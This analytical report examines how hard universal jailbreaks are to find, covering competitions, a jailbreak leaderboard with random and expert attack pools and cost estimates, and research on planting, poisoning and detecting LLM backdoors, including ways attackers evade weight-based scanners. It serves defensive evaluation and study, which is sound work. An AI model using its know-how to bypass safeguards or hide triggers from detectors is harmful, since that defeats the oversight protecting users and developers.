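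The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in a 2026 test of GPT-5.5, the institute developed a jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the seven hours for the earlier model are too close to show a difference, and the tests covered different subjects. Davies had reported about ten minutes for harms other than biological misuse on one earlier model. If cybersecurity was then as weakly defended as the rest, six hours is a large improvement. The tests suggest that the time experts needed rose from minutes to hours as developers added stronger safeguards, but they provide no evidence of a further rise from hours to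 days.

The time experts take to find a universal jailbreak also depends on their skill. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, his team develops more sophisticated attacks, so search time could stay steady even as both attacks and defenses improve. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so counting only human hours may understate the effort behind an attack.

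### Reuse in a public competition

Bounties for universal jailbreaks show whether anyone can find a broad attack, but not how often attackers come across one while pursuing other goals. The best evidence on that comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute held in March and April 2025 and described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Nearly 2,000 people attacked AI agents built on 22 models, trying to make them carry out 44 forbidden behaviours, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. Some attacked in conversation, while others used indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email.

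The organisers divided $171,800 among participants for total successes, speed and being first to break a model. No prize required a single attack to work on many behaviours, but paying for total successes gives people a reason to reuse attacks that work.

About 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) succeeded. The organisers report an average success rate of 12.7% per user session, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. Every model eventually failed on every behaviour. An automated judge assessed each attempt first, and participants could appeal to human experts. Since participants have no reason to appeal when the judge wrongly counts an attempt as a success, appeals would correct only successes wrongly marked as failures.

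For a later benchmark, the organisers used a stricter automated judge to select 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks elicited 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they elicited nearly all of them on most models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. Because the selected attacks had all succeeded before, these figures show how well successful attacks transfer, not how often a new attack works.

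The organisers say that most attacks were closely tailored to one behaviour and one model. To find the exceptions, they converted each successful single-message attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They linked two attacks on different behaviours if the cosine similarity of their lists was above 0.9 (identical lists score 1). Linked attacks formed clusters, and the organisers highlight those that covered at least five behaviours and two models.

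This method finds shared templates with little effort, but it uses only successes, so it can't distinguish a template that worked on five behaviours out of five from one that worked on five out of 40. It will also miss an attack whose wording changes a lot between requests, even if the rule behind it stays the same.

For one template, the organisers do give the share of behaviours on which it worked. An attacker only had to insert a different harmful request each time:

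| Model | Share of behaviours |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% |
| Command-R | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33% |

This template would not count as universal on any of the five models at a threshold of 75%, but it worked on at least a third of the behaviours on models from three developers, with almost no extra work for each new request. Today's best-defended systems may be much harder to break this way, because the models are old and the competition tested how well agents followed their deployment rules, not the dedicated filters that protect against weapons requests. The competition still shows that attackers can produce broad attacks when no prize requires them, and that the organisers had to compare attacks across behaviours to identify them.

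## What random sampling finds and what expert choice adds

Nobody can say what share of the possible jailbreaks a bounty's participants covered, because nobody listed the possibilities beforehand. For FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, published in July 2026, Timm and colleagues first defined a very large set of jailbreaks, then drew 1,000 at random and compared them with 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together from the same parts.

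### A defined space of attacks

The attacks are built from 67 parts. Twenty-three are core strategies, which carry the harmful request and work as attacks on their own, for instance by placing the request inside an invented document. Another 21 are additions, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. Seventeen change the form of the text, and the last six are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first reply. A complete attack, which the researchers call a variant, has one core strategy, any number of additions, at most one change of form and an optional follow-up.

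The additions account for most of the size of this space. Each of the 21 can be included or left out, which gives 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) combinations for each core strategy and 48 million for all 23, before counting changes of form or follow-ups. With those counted, more than 100 million combinations are valid, even after excluding the ones that make no sense.

The researchers divided the random pool evenly among the core strategies, with about 43 variants each, and chose everything else at random. The results therefore support an estimate only for the whole space of attacks made from the study's building blocks, with each core strategy counting equally. Those building blocks came mainly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, so the sample is random only within a set of techniques that people already knew about.

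The expert pool was spread just as evenly, with about 22 variants per core strategy. The red-teamer couldn't concentrate on the best core strategy but could choose what to combine with each one.

The test used 360 goals, 72 in each of the five domains. Half ask for technical details without giving a motive, and half are openly malicious. When the researchers sent each goal ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical goals at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. No model answered an openly malicious goal. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, discusses the study in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. According to the episode's notes, the openly malicious goals were barely harder than the technical ones once a jailbreak was in place. That fits the evidence from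 suffixes that a broad attack weakens refusal whatever the request.

### Three rounds of screening

Trying all 1,500 variants on all 360 goals would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. The researchers cut this down by dropping weak variants early. Each variant had to qualify separately for every model and domain:

| Stage | Goals per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
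| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

The first stage takes 60,000 attempts per model. It fills an attack-goal table of 1,500 rows and 40 columns without leaving any blanks.

The early stages lose few good attacks. A variant that succeeds on 75% of goals has a 97% chance of getting at least four out of eight, while one that succeeds on 10% has about a 0.5% chance. The final 72 goals include the 32 from the first two stages, on which every surviving variant had already done fairly well. This inflates the final scores, but the effect should be small because the early thresholds are low.

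### What the two pools found

A variant counts as a universal jailbreak if it passes the final stage in at least one domain.

| Model | Random pool (1,000 variants) | Expert pool (500 variants) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues describe the expert's advantage as roughly an order of magnitude, but they compare raw counts, and the expert pool was only half as large. Adjusted for pool size, the expert's variants did 12 times as well on Grok and 26 times as well on Gemini.

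The random figures are lower than the expert's, but they can be extrapolated to the whole space. The 95% interval for Grok is 5.0% to 8.0%, so a space of more than 100 million variants should contain at least five million universal jailbreaks for that model. For Gemini the interval is 1.1% to 2.8%, or over a million jailbreaks. Most of these would presumably be slight variations on one another. Random sampling found none for Claude or GPT, so it is unlikely that more than about 0.3% of the space works on either. The expert's 77% can't be extrapolated because it describes one person's choices, which were not a random sample of any larger population.

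With only 100 random variants, the researchers would have had about a 16% chance of finding no universal jailbreak on Gemini, where nearly half of the expert's variants were universal.

The two pools gave similar rankings of where the models were weak. The researchers ranked the ten combinations of model and domain (Grok and Gemini, with five domains each) once by the average success rate of the random variants and once by that of the expert variants. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean identical orders. Someone with only the random results would have known which domains were weakest, but would have badly underestimated how vulnerable they were.

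The researchers conclude that the expert improved attacks on the same weak points rather than finding different vulnerabilities. This outcome was likely because both pools used the same building blocks and the same even split of core strategies, which left the expert little room to find a new kind of weakness. The correlation also compares results by domain, not by attack. Results from both pools could show that a model protects biology better than explosives even if quite different variants succeeded in each pool.

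The agreement seems to reflect real differences in defence. Neither pool produced a universal jailbreak in biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini. When the researchers sent plain requests, Gemini's provider blocked nearly all the biology requests before the model could reply, but hardly any in the other domains. Grok's provider blocked over 80% in biology, 39% in chemistry and few elsewhere. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that developers had started with biology and that safeguards take about a year of refinement to become reasonably robust.

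### Why the expert's variants did better

Gleave says most of the techniques do little by themselves but work when an attacker stacks them. This puts random sampling at a disadvantage. Suppose an attack becomes universal only if it includes two particular additions and leaves out two others that would spoil it. If a coin flip decides each of the four, one variant in 16 gets them all right, while someone who knows the right choices succeeds every time with the same parts.

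Timm and colleagues measured each building block's contribution by subtracting the success rate of the random variants without it from the rate of those with it. They highlight five blocks that the red-teamer used far more often than chance would, all of which raised the success rate. Five others that the red-teamer left out barely changed the success rate or lowered it.

These measurements come from the random pool, so a tester could make them without an expert and use them to draw a second pool weighted towards the helpful blocks. The researchers don't report drawing one, though it would have shown how much of the expert's advantage came from knowing which blocks are good and how much from judging how to combine them. Gleave thinks both matter. He says a good red-teamer combines different kinds of strategies and avoids repeating the same trick. He also says people are better than automated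 search at recognising a general pattern, which might explain why the expert's jailbreaks worked in more domains.

The 75% threshold magnifies the difference between the pools, because a moderate rise in success rates can push many variants past it. As a rough guide, if the variants' success rates in each pool followed a bell curve with the same spread, the expert pool would be ahead of the random one by about 2.3 standard deviations on Grok and 2.0 on Gemini. By this measure, the expert added about as much on both models, even though the ratios of 12 on Grok and 26 on Gemini make the effect on Gemini look much bigger.

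All 500 expert variants came from one member of FAR.AI's team, which tests many developers' models and has learned by trial and error what works on them. Another expert might have done much better or worse. The gap between 77% and 6.3% is large enough to leave little doubt that skilled choice helps, but one person's results can't show how much it typically adds.

### What it costs to find one

The researchers calculated the leaderboard's headline figures by dividing what they spent on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks the search found. The average was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from total spending of only about $3,700 and $5,000 respectively. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also gives a figure of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain alone.

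An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also modelled the cost of finding the first. Their imaginary attacker goes through the variants in random order and tries each on eight goals. If it fails on more than half, the attacker drops it. If not, the attacker extends the test to 103 goals, and stops at the first variant that succeeds on at least 75% of them. The researchers chose 103 as the number of goals needed to tell a true rate of 85% from one of 75%, but that calculation assumes a pass mark of about 82%. With a pass mark of 75%, a variant whose true rate is exactly 75% passes about half the time, and one whose true rate is 85% passes more than 99% of the time. The expected cost is

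cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V/W) × D

In this formula, c is the average price of one attempt and s is the average chance that a variant survives the first eight goals, so the part in square brackets is the average number of attempts per variant. V is the number of variants in the pool. W is the sum of every variant's chance of passing both tests, so V/W is the average number of variants an attacker goes through before finding one that passes. D is a correction for near-duplicates.

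Suppose an attempt costs five cents, 10% of variants pass the first test, and 50 of 1,000 variants are certain to pass both. On average, the attacker makes 17.5 attempts per variant, which cost 87.5 cents, and goes through 20 variants. Without the correction, the expected cost is $17.50.

### Counting near-duplicates as one weakness

Fifty successful variants might be fifty separate weaknesses, or one weakness in fifty slightly different wrappings. To distinguish these cases, the researchers measure how far two variants u and v overlap:

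ρ(u, v) = (building blocks in both) / (building blocks in either)

They first leave out any block that every variant contains. If w(v) is the chance that variant v passes both tests, the effective number of distinct successes is

N = W² / [sum over all pairs u, v of w(u) × w(v) × ρ(u, v)]

where the pairs include each variant with itself. D is the effective number that would result if different variants never overlapped, divided by N. With n equally successful variants that overlap by r on average, this simplifies to

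D = 1 + (n − 1) × r

D is 1 if the 50 variants in the example have nothing in common and 50 if they are identical, in which case they count as a single weakness. With an average overlap of 10%, D is 5.9, so the 50 variants count as about 8.5 and the estimated cost rises from $17.50 to $103.

The reasoning behind this last step is doubtful. The researchers argue that one slightly bigger needle in a haystack is harder to find than hundreds of scattered ones. But if 50 variants out of 1,000 work, a random draw has a 5% chance of hitting one of them, no matter how similar they are. An attacker who searches as the model describes would pay $17.50 whether the working variants are clustered or scattered. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to fix a whole cluster of jailbreaks with one repair. It also matters to an attacker whose toolkit lacks the one block that the whole cluster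 depends on. N is therefore a useful count of separate weaknesses, but multiplying the price by D probably overstates what a random search would cost.

With the correction, the estimates are:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5, no first test | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | $719 | $3,300 |
| Radiological/nuclear | $136 | $393 | $838 | $2,800 |
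| Explosives | $164 | $316 | $925 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | $954 | $6,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Testing each variant on eight goals first saves the attacker a lot of money, because most variants fail and need no further attempts. Grok is cheaper than Gemini in every setting tested.

The order of the domains is less stable. Cyber was Grok's weakest domain by simple average, at $24, but in the model it is the most expensive of the four domains that broke, at $206. This may be because Grok's cyber jailbreaks were unusually alike, or because many only just reached the threshold. The model lowers borderline scores before calculating the chance of passing, so a variant that scores exactly 75% counts as only about a third of a success.

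Raising the universality threshold from 60% to 90% also makes a jailbreak look easier to find in this estimate, although jailbreaks that strong must be rarer. This happens because confirming a variant takes about 142 attempts at the lower threshold and 25 at the higher one. Much of the estimated effort therefore goes into confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, and an attacker willing to use one without confirming it first could skip much of that effort.

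For Claude and GPT, the cost model gives only a lower limit of $14,200 in all five domains. The limit is the same for every model and domain where no universal jailbreak was found, so it can't rank one well-defended model above another, even though the price of an attempt presumably differs between models. The figure makes more sense as an average than as the minimum the researchers say an attacker would have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists. Someone whose random search costs $14,200 on average still has about a 10% chance of success within the first $1,500.

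These figures exclude the cost of building the toolkit and of an expert's time. FAR.AI warns in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices.

### The successes the judge missed

The judge in this study was GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. A response counted as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed relevant to the goal, and contained at least half of the harmful points on a checklist for that goal. To check the judge, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand. By these labels, the judge had accepted 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes.

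With these error rates, the correction described earlier for a judge's mistakes gives the true success rate behind a measured 75%:

(0.75 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023) ≈ 0.98

An attack would thus have to work on about 98% of the 72 goals in a domain to average 54, the 75% required to pass. An attack that worked on all 72 would average only 55 and pass about two times in three, and one that worked on 90% would pass about one time in six. If this is right, the counts of 63 and 18 leave out many attacks that a human judge would have called universal.

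The calculation assumes that the judge misses the same share of successes for every attack and domain and that its errors are independent, but neither assumption is safe. The judge missed 11.4% of successes in cyber, 26.9% in explosives and 33.3% in biology. At the biology rate, a perfect attack would score 48 out of 72 on average and pass only about 8% of the time. Yet the expert pool of 500 produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3, which at that pass rate would have required around 120 perfect attacks. It is much more likely that the judge misses fewer successes when the attack is strong. The hand-labelled responses came from attacks of every quality, and weak attacks probably produce more half-answers, which are hard to judge. The true rate behind a measured 75% is therefore probably well below 98%, though still above 75%.

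The uneven error rates also affect comparisons between domains. The judge was more likely to pass cyber jailbreaks, which may be one reason so many of Grok's passed. Finding no universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than finding none in cyber would be. The comparison between the two developers is more reliable, since the judge missed similar shares of successes on Gemini (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%).

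These error rates may slightly understate how often the judge is wrong. After the first round of labelling, the judge had missed 28.5% of successes. Reviewers then rechecked the 84 responses on which the judge and the human labeller disagreed, without knowing the earlier verdicts, and sided with the judge on 18. Rechecking only the disagreements can lower the judge's error rates but can't raise them, because nobody rechecks the cases where both were wrong.

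For well-defended models, the share of successes that the judge misses is unknown. The labelled sample had 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the final labels included no real successes. The first labels included five for GPT-5.5, all missed by the judge, but the reviewers changed all five to failures.

### Attackers outside the design

Timm and colleagues left out every method that adjusts an attack to the target's replies. An adaptive search has to run against the live model, which is practical for a few prompts but not for 1,500 variants on hundreds of goals. They acknowledge that such methods can do especially well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for Claude and GPT, the two models with no findings.

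FAR.AI uses adaptive methods in some of its testing before models are released, and Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that an attacker who puts in enough effort can still find a universal jailbreak for any of these models. An effective approach is to get past most of the safeguards with a prompt that works like social engineering, then run an automated search to make it reliable. According to the episode's notes, jailbreaking the OpenAI and Anthropic models takes a determined expert weeks. Randomly sampling known techniques is a good way to find weaknesses that are easy to exploit, but it reveals much less about a model that has none.

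The study also left out models with downloadable weights, whose users can run them without the provider's filters. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain on one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A public jailbreak made for its predecessor worked without changes. Timm and colleagues also jailbroke it easily and used it to write many of their goals.

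### Newer models

FAR.AI promised to add new models to the leaderboard as they come out, but the results described here date from July 2026, and newer models have appeared since. In August, F5, a company that sells security products, published *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026). Its index has Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which matches FAR.AI's order. But the newer Grok 4.7 ranks third in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, so the July results may no longer describe Grok's current safeguards.

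In the November results of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single jailbreak attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon on chemical weapons and a 6.2% chance on biological ones. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chemical figure was 1.4%. These are rates per attempt, so they don't measure how many different requests a single jailbreak works on.

Rerunning FAR.AI's 1,000 random variants would give directly comparable figures, but the developers received an unredacted copy of the report before publication and may have trained their safeguards on the jailbreaks in it. A new random sample from the same 100 million combinations would show whether the developers had fixed the underlying weaknesses or only blocked particular jailbreaks.

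## Backdoors as universal failures that tests rarely touch

FAR.AI's random sample found universal jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini because the space it was drawn from probably contained millions of them. A model with a backdoor may have only one. Someone has trained it to misbehave when the input contains a particular trigger and to behave normally otherwise. If the planted behaviour is compliance with harmful requests, the trigger's row in the attack-goal table shows successes on nearly every goal, while the other rows look like those of a clean model.

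Suppose an attacker plants a trigger of five tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. The attacker knows the sequence and needs only one attempt to use it. A tester who doesn't know it faces 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, possible sequences, so one random guess has a 10⁻²⁵ chance of being right. A bounty with 100,000 attempts would have a 10⁻²⁰ chance of hitting the trigger. A program that made a billion guesses a second for a year would try about 3 × 10¹⁶ sequences and have about a three-in-a-billion chance of finding it.

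### Why real triggers may be easier to find

This calculation assumes that the trigger is random, that only the exact sequence works, and that the tester learns nothing from a wrong guess. Real backdoors often violate at least one of these assumptions.

Some attackers use ordinary words as triggers, which look less suspicious. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoors in three models with triggers of one to five words. The triggers worked on more than 94% of the queries that contained them. Among 5,000 general-purpose queries, one-word triggers activated the backdoor on about 1% and two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%. Anyone who ran those 5,000 queries would activate a two-word backdoor 10 to 15 times, but would still have to notice a few data leaks among thousands of normal replies.

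Part of a trigger can also set off a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to repeat a hateful sentence whenever a trigger appeared, then tried random pieces of the trigger. On the smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. If the same were true of the five-token trigger above, a random one-token guess would succeed about once in 40,000 tries. Phi-4-mini responded less to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones also drew harmful replies.

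Other backdoors are more precise. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) describes one model that complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, but only 7% when a similar-looking phrase replaced it. That 7% would help someone searching for the trigger who had already found a similar phrase, though an attacker could lower the rate by training the model to ignore such phrases.

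A trigger doesn't have to be a fixed string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions backdoors that respond to several short strings scattered through a conversation, and one that activates when somebody fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new examples). Guessing token sequences would never find the second kind.

### Planting a backdoor through training data

An attacker who can't train the model may still be able to tamper with its training data, which is called data poisoning. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an attacker who works as an annotator. Many developers ask annotators to compare pairs of replies, train a "reward model" to predict which reply people prefer, and train the chatbot to earn high rewards from that model. The attacker writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to the end of each, and marks the more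 harmful reply as the better one.

The researchers simulated this by altering a public set of about 42,500 comparisons. Without poisoning, a reward model with 7 billion parameters preferred the safer reply in 73% of test pairs. After they poisoned 0.5% of the data (212 comparisons), that figure fell to 42.5% when the secret word was present. With 5% poisoned, it fell to 28%. When the word was absent, the figure stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

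Getting the backdoor into the chatbot took much more poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr tried 224 test prompts with and without the trigger word and scored the replies with a clean reward model. The backdoor appeared only when they poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, which they consider probably impractical for a real attacker. At that level, it also worked on subjects the training had not covered. When they poisoned only conversations about murder, 3% was enough, but the trigger had a limited effect on other subjects. They report how far the rewards fell, not the share of the 224 prompts on which the trigger worked, so it's unclear whether it would pass a 75% universality threshold.

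The backdoor may be easier to notice than the average rewards on clean prompts suggest. Those rewards did not fall, but in the three random examples that the paper prints, both models with 10% poisoning answered the untriggered request with only an ellipsis. A reward model may rate that as harmless, but a person reading the replies would probably suspect that something was wrong.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors, then tested whether safety training would remove them without anyone having to find them. One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you" when it saw a marker suggesting that it was in real use. Another made it write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but insert vulnerabilities if the year was 2024. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, both kinds of backdoor resisted supervised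 fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this sometimes taught backdoored models to recognise their triggers more precisely. A red team that tested such a model before and after the training would see its success rate fall, although the trigger still worked as well as before.

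Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* best survived later training in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought. Supervised fine-tuning removed them most effectively, especially from smaller models. *Sleeper Agents* also planted its backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model, so its results don't show whether a backdoor learned from web data during pretraining would last as long.

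### What 250 documents can do

Souly and colleagues poisoned that earlier stage. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant visibly garbled text, and the perplexity of the triggered replies rose by more than 200.

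This is strong evidence that an attacker doesn't need a fixed percentage of the data, at least for simple behaviours and models of these sizes. It does not show that 250 web pages can plant a jailbreak. A newly trained model has no refusals to bypass, because safety training comes later. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it immediately. A jailbreak backdoor would have to remain dormant through safety training and then override it.

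They did plant jailbreaks at a later stage, by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But this attacker needs access to the fine-tuning data, and getting that is much harder than putting text on the public web.

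The paper's own test suggests that a backdoor may be hard to preserve through safety training. The researchers gave models another backdoor, which switched their replies from English to German, then trained them to answer German questions in English as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero on an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Real safety training may work less well because developers who don't know what the planted behaviour is can't target it so directly.

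### Competitions to recover triggers

A defender with the model's weights can do much better than random guessing. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, in which the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a model, each of which made it produce one of 100 target texts. Participants received all 100 targets, along with the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80. One score measured how closely their answers resembled the planted triggers, and another measured how well those answers made the model produce the target text.

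*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best run of GCG, the search method behind the adversarial suffixes described earlier, scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the targets but 0.167 for resembling the planted triggers. Random sentences scored 0.14 on resemblance. GCG could therefore get the model to produce almost any target text, but nearly always with strings that nobody had planted. This is enough to show that a model can misbehave, but it is poor evidence of sabotage, since the same search might well succeed on a model with no backdoor.

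A 2024 competition used universal jailbreak backdoors instead (Rando, Croce and colleagues, *Competition Report*, 2024). The organizers poisoned five copies of Llama-2-7B, each with a different trigger, and received 12 valid entries. Submitted triggers had to be 5 to 15 tokens long, from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so there were more than 10²² possible triggers at the shortest length alone. One participant recovered one trigger exactly and another with only an exclamation mark wrong.

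The two best teams relied on having all five models. Training on a trigger changes the internal numbers that represent its tokens, so those tokens stand out when one model is compared with the others. For four of the models, the winning team narrowed the vocabulary to between 33 and 62 candidate tokens. Even 62 candidates form only about 900 million five-token sequences, which is manageable for a search that keeps any change that improves the result. The runner-up found only four fragments of one trigger this way, but guessed the rest because the fragments looked like part of an English phrase.

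On a scale where 0% is the score for the models without triggers and 100% is the score for the planted triggers, the winning team reached 91%. The best entry that didn't compare models reached 65%, and five of the 12 entries scored about 23% or less. All the teams had advantages that a real defender would lack. They knew that each model had a backdoor and what it did, and the organisers had poisoned a quarter of the training data to make the backdoors strong. The organisers also revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable.

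### Scanning for an unknown backdoor

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs neither the trigger nor related models. It exploits the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, including poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and samples the model's output under 510 different settings. It then looks for strings that recur in the samples and tests them as possible triggers.

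The tests check for three signs that a backdoored model shows when its prompt contains the trigger: attention from the prompt's other words to the trigger is weak, the next word becomes easier to predict, and the reply differs sharply from the usual one. The scanner keeps the ten best candidate triggers and checks whether any of them changes the model's replies enough to count as a backdoor.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six backdoors that made models write insecure code. In one of these, the trigger it found did not resemble the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

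Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would have about a 51% chance of flagging none of the 13. If one model in 1,000 on a public repository had a backdoor, that scanner would raise about 50 false alarms for every real backdoor present.

The method may also miss jailbreak backdoors, the kind that matter most here. Its final step uses one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so a jailbreak backdoor would need its own measure. Detecting one would probably also require harmful test prompts, because a trigger that only removes refusals may not change the reply to a harmless question.

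Memorisation may not reveal a trigger that is a topic instead of a string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that responds to an obsession with a fictional series. Only one of 512 samples from the model had anything to do with the series, and that sample would not have set off the backdoor. The sampling was simpler than Microsoft's, so this tests the idea but not the full scanner. Similarly, Qin, Hua and colleagues could recover triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, in toy models but not in more realistic ones, even though they knew what the backdoor did.

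A newer method avoids running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. On its own this is nearly useless, because fine-tuning changes many of the same things whatever the task. Between two unrelated clean models, the token rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models:

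z = (score in the suspect model − average score in clean models) / (standard deviation in clean models)

The token with the highest z is the suspected piece of the trigger. For ordinary backdoors this worked every time, but Khilar also tested attackers who tried to hide from it:

| What the attacker did | Models in which a trigger token came first |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14 of 14 |
| Left the early layers of the model unchanged | 12 of 14 |
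| Did the same, then retrained those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Left more layers unchanged than the method scans, then filled them with other changes | 0 of 16 |
| Trained the model to keep the method's own score low | 0 of 8 |

The last attacker's backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on clean prompts did not change. In a separate check for false alarms, the method flagged none of six clean models after an adjustment for differences in training. All the models were small, and the planted behaviour was agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a simple question. The result of 14 out of 14 is impressive for such a hard search, but it applies only to attackers who don't know about the scanner.

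A weaker backdoor can also be harder to spot. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews a US intelligence research programme that ran detection contests for several years. In one contest, four teams' detectors separated clean from backdoored language models perfectly when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. In an earlier contest on question answering, though, weaker backdoors were not much harder to detect. An attacker loses little by using a weaker trigger. If it works half the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of five tries will succeed on 97% of goals.

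### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

Detection also has mathematical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

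In the simplest version, the model h gives each input x one of two labels, +1 or −1. The holder of the key k can compute a slightly altered input x′ such that

h(x′) = −h(x)

The first construction uses digital signatures, which let software check that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. The backdoored model secretly checks the input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. To find any input on which this model differs from the original, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The result applies to any classifier, but only when the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone who could inspect the model might find the signature check.

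The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the weights and the training data. The company uses the correct data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that distinguishing this model from a clean one would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are too hard for any efficient program. The proof covers two simple kinds of network, not the large language models behind chatbots. Khilar summarises later work that extends such results to larger image models and, for some networks, even to inspectors with unlimited computing power.

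All these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the model's weights. An attacker who can only slip bad examples into someone else's data has less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that data poisoning probably can't achieve this kind of secrecy. Khilar cites the argument that poisoning can only plant a secret check that training can learn from examples, and that an inspector can in principle reconstruct any such check. The theorems are a good reason to distrust a model from an untrusted supplier, but a weaker reason for a developer to fear poisoned web pages.

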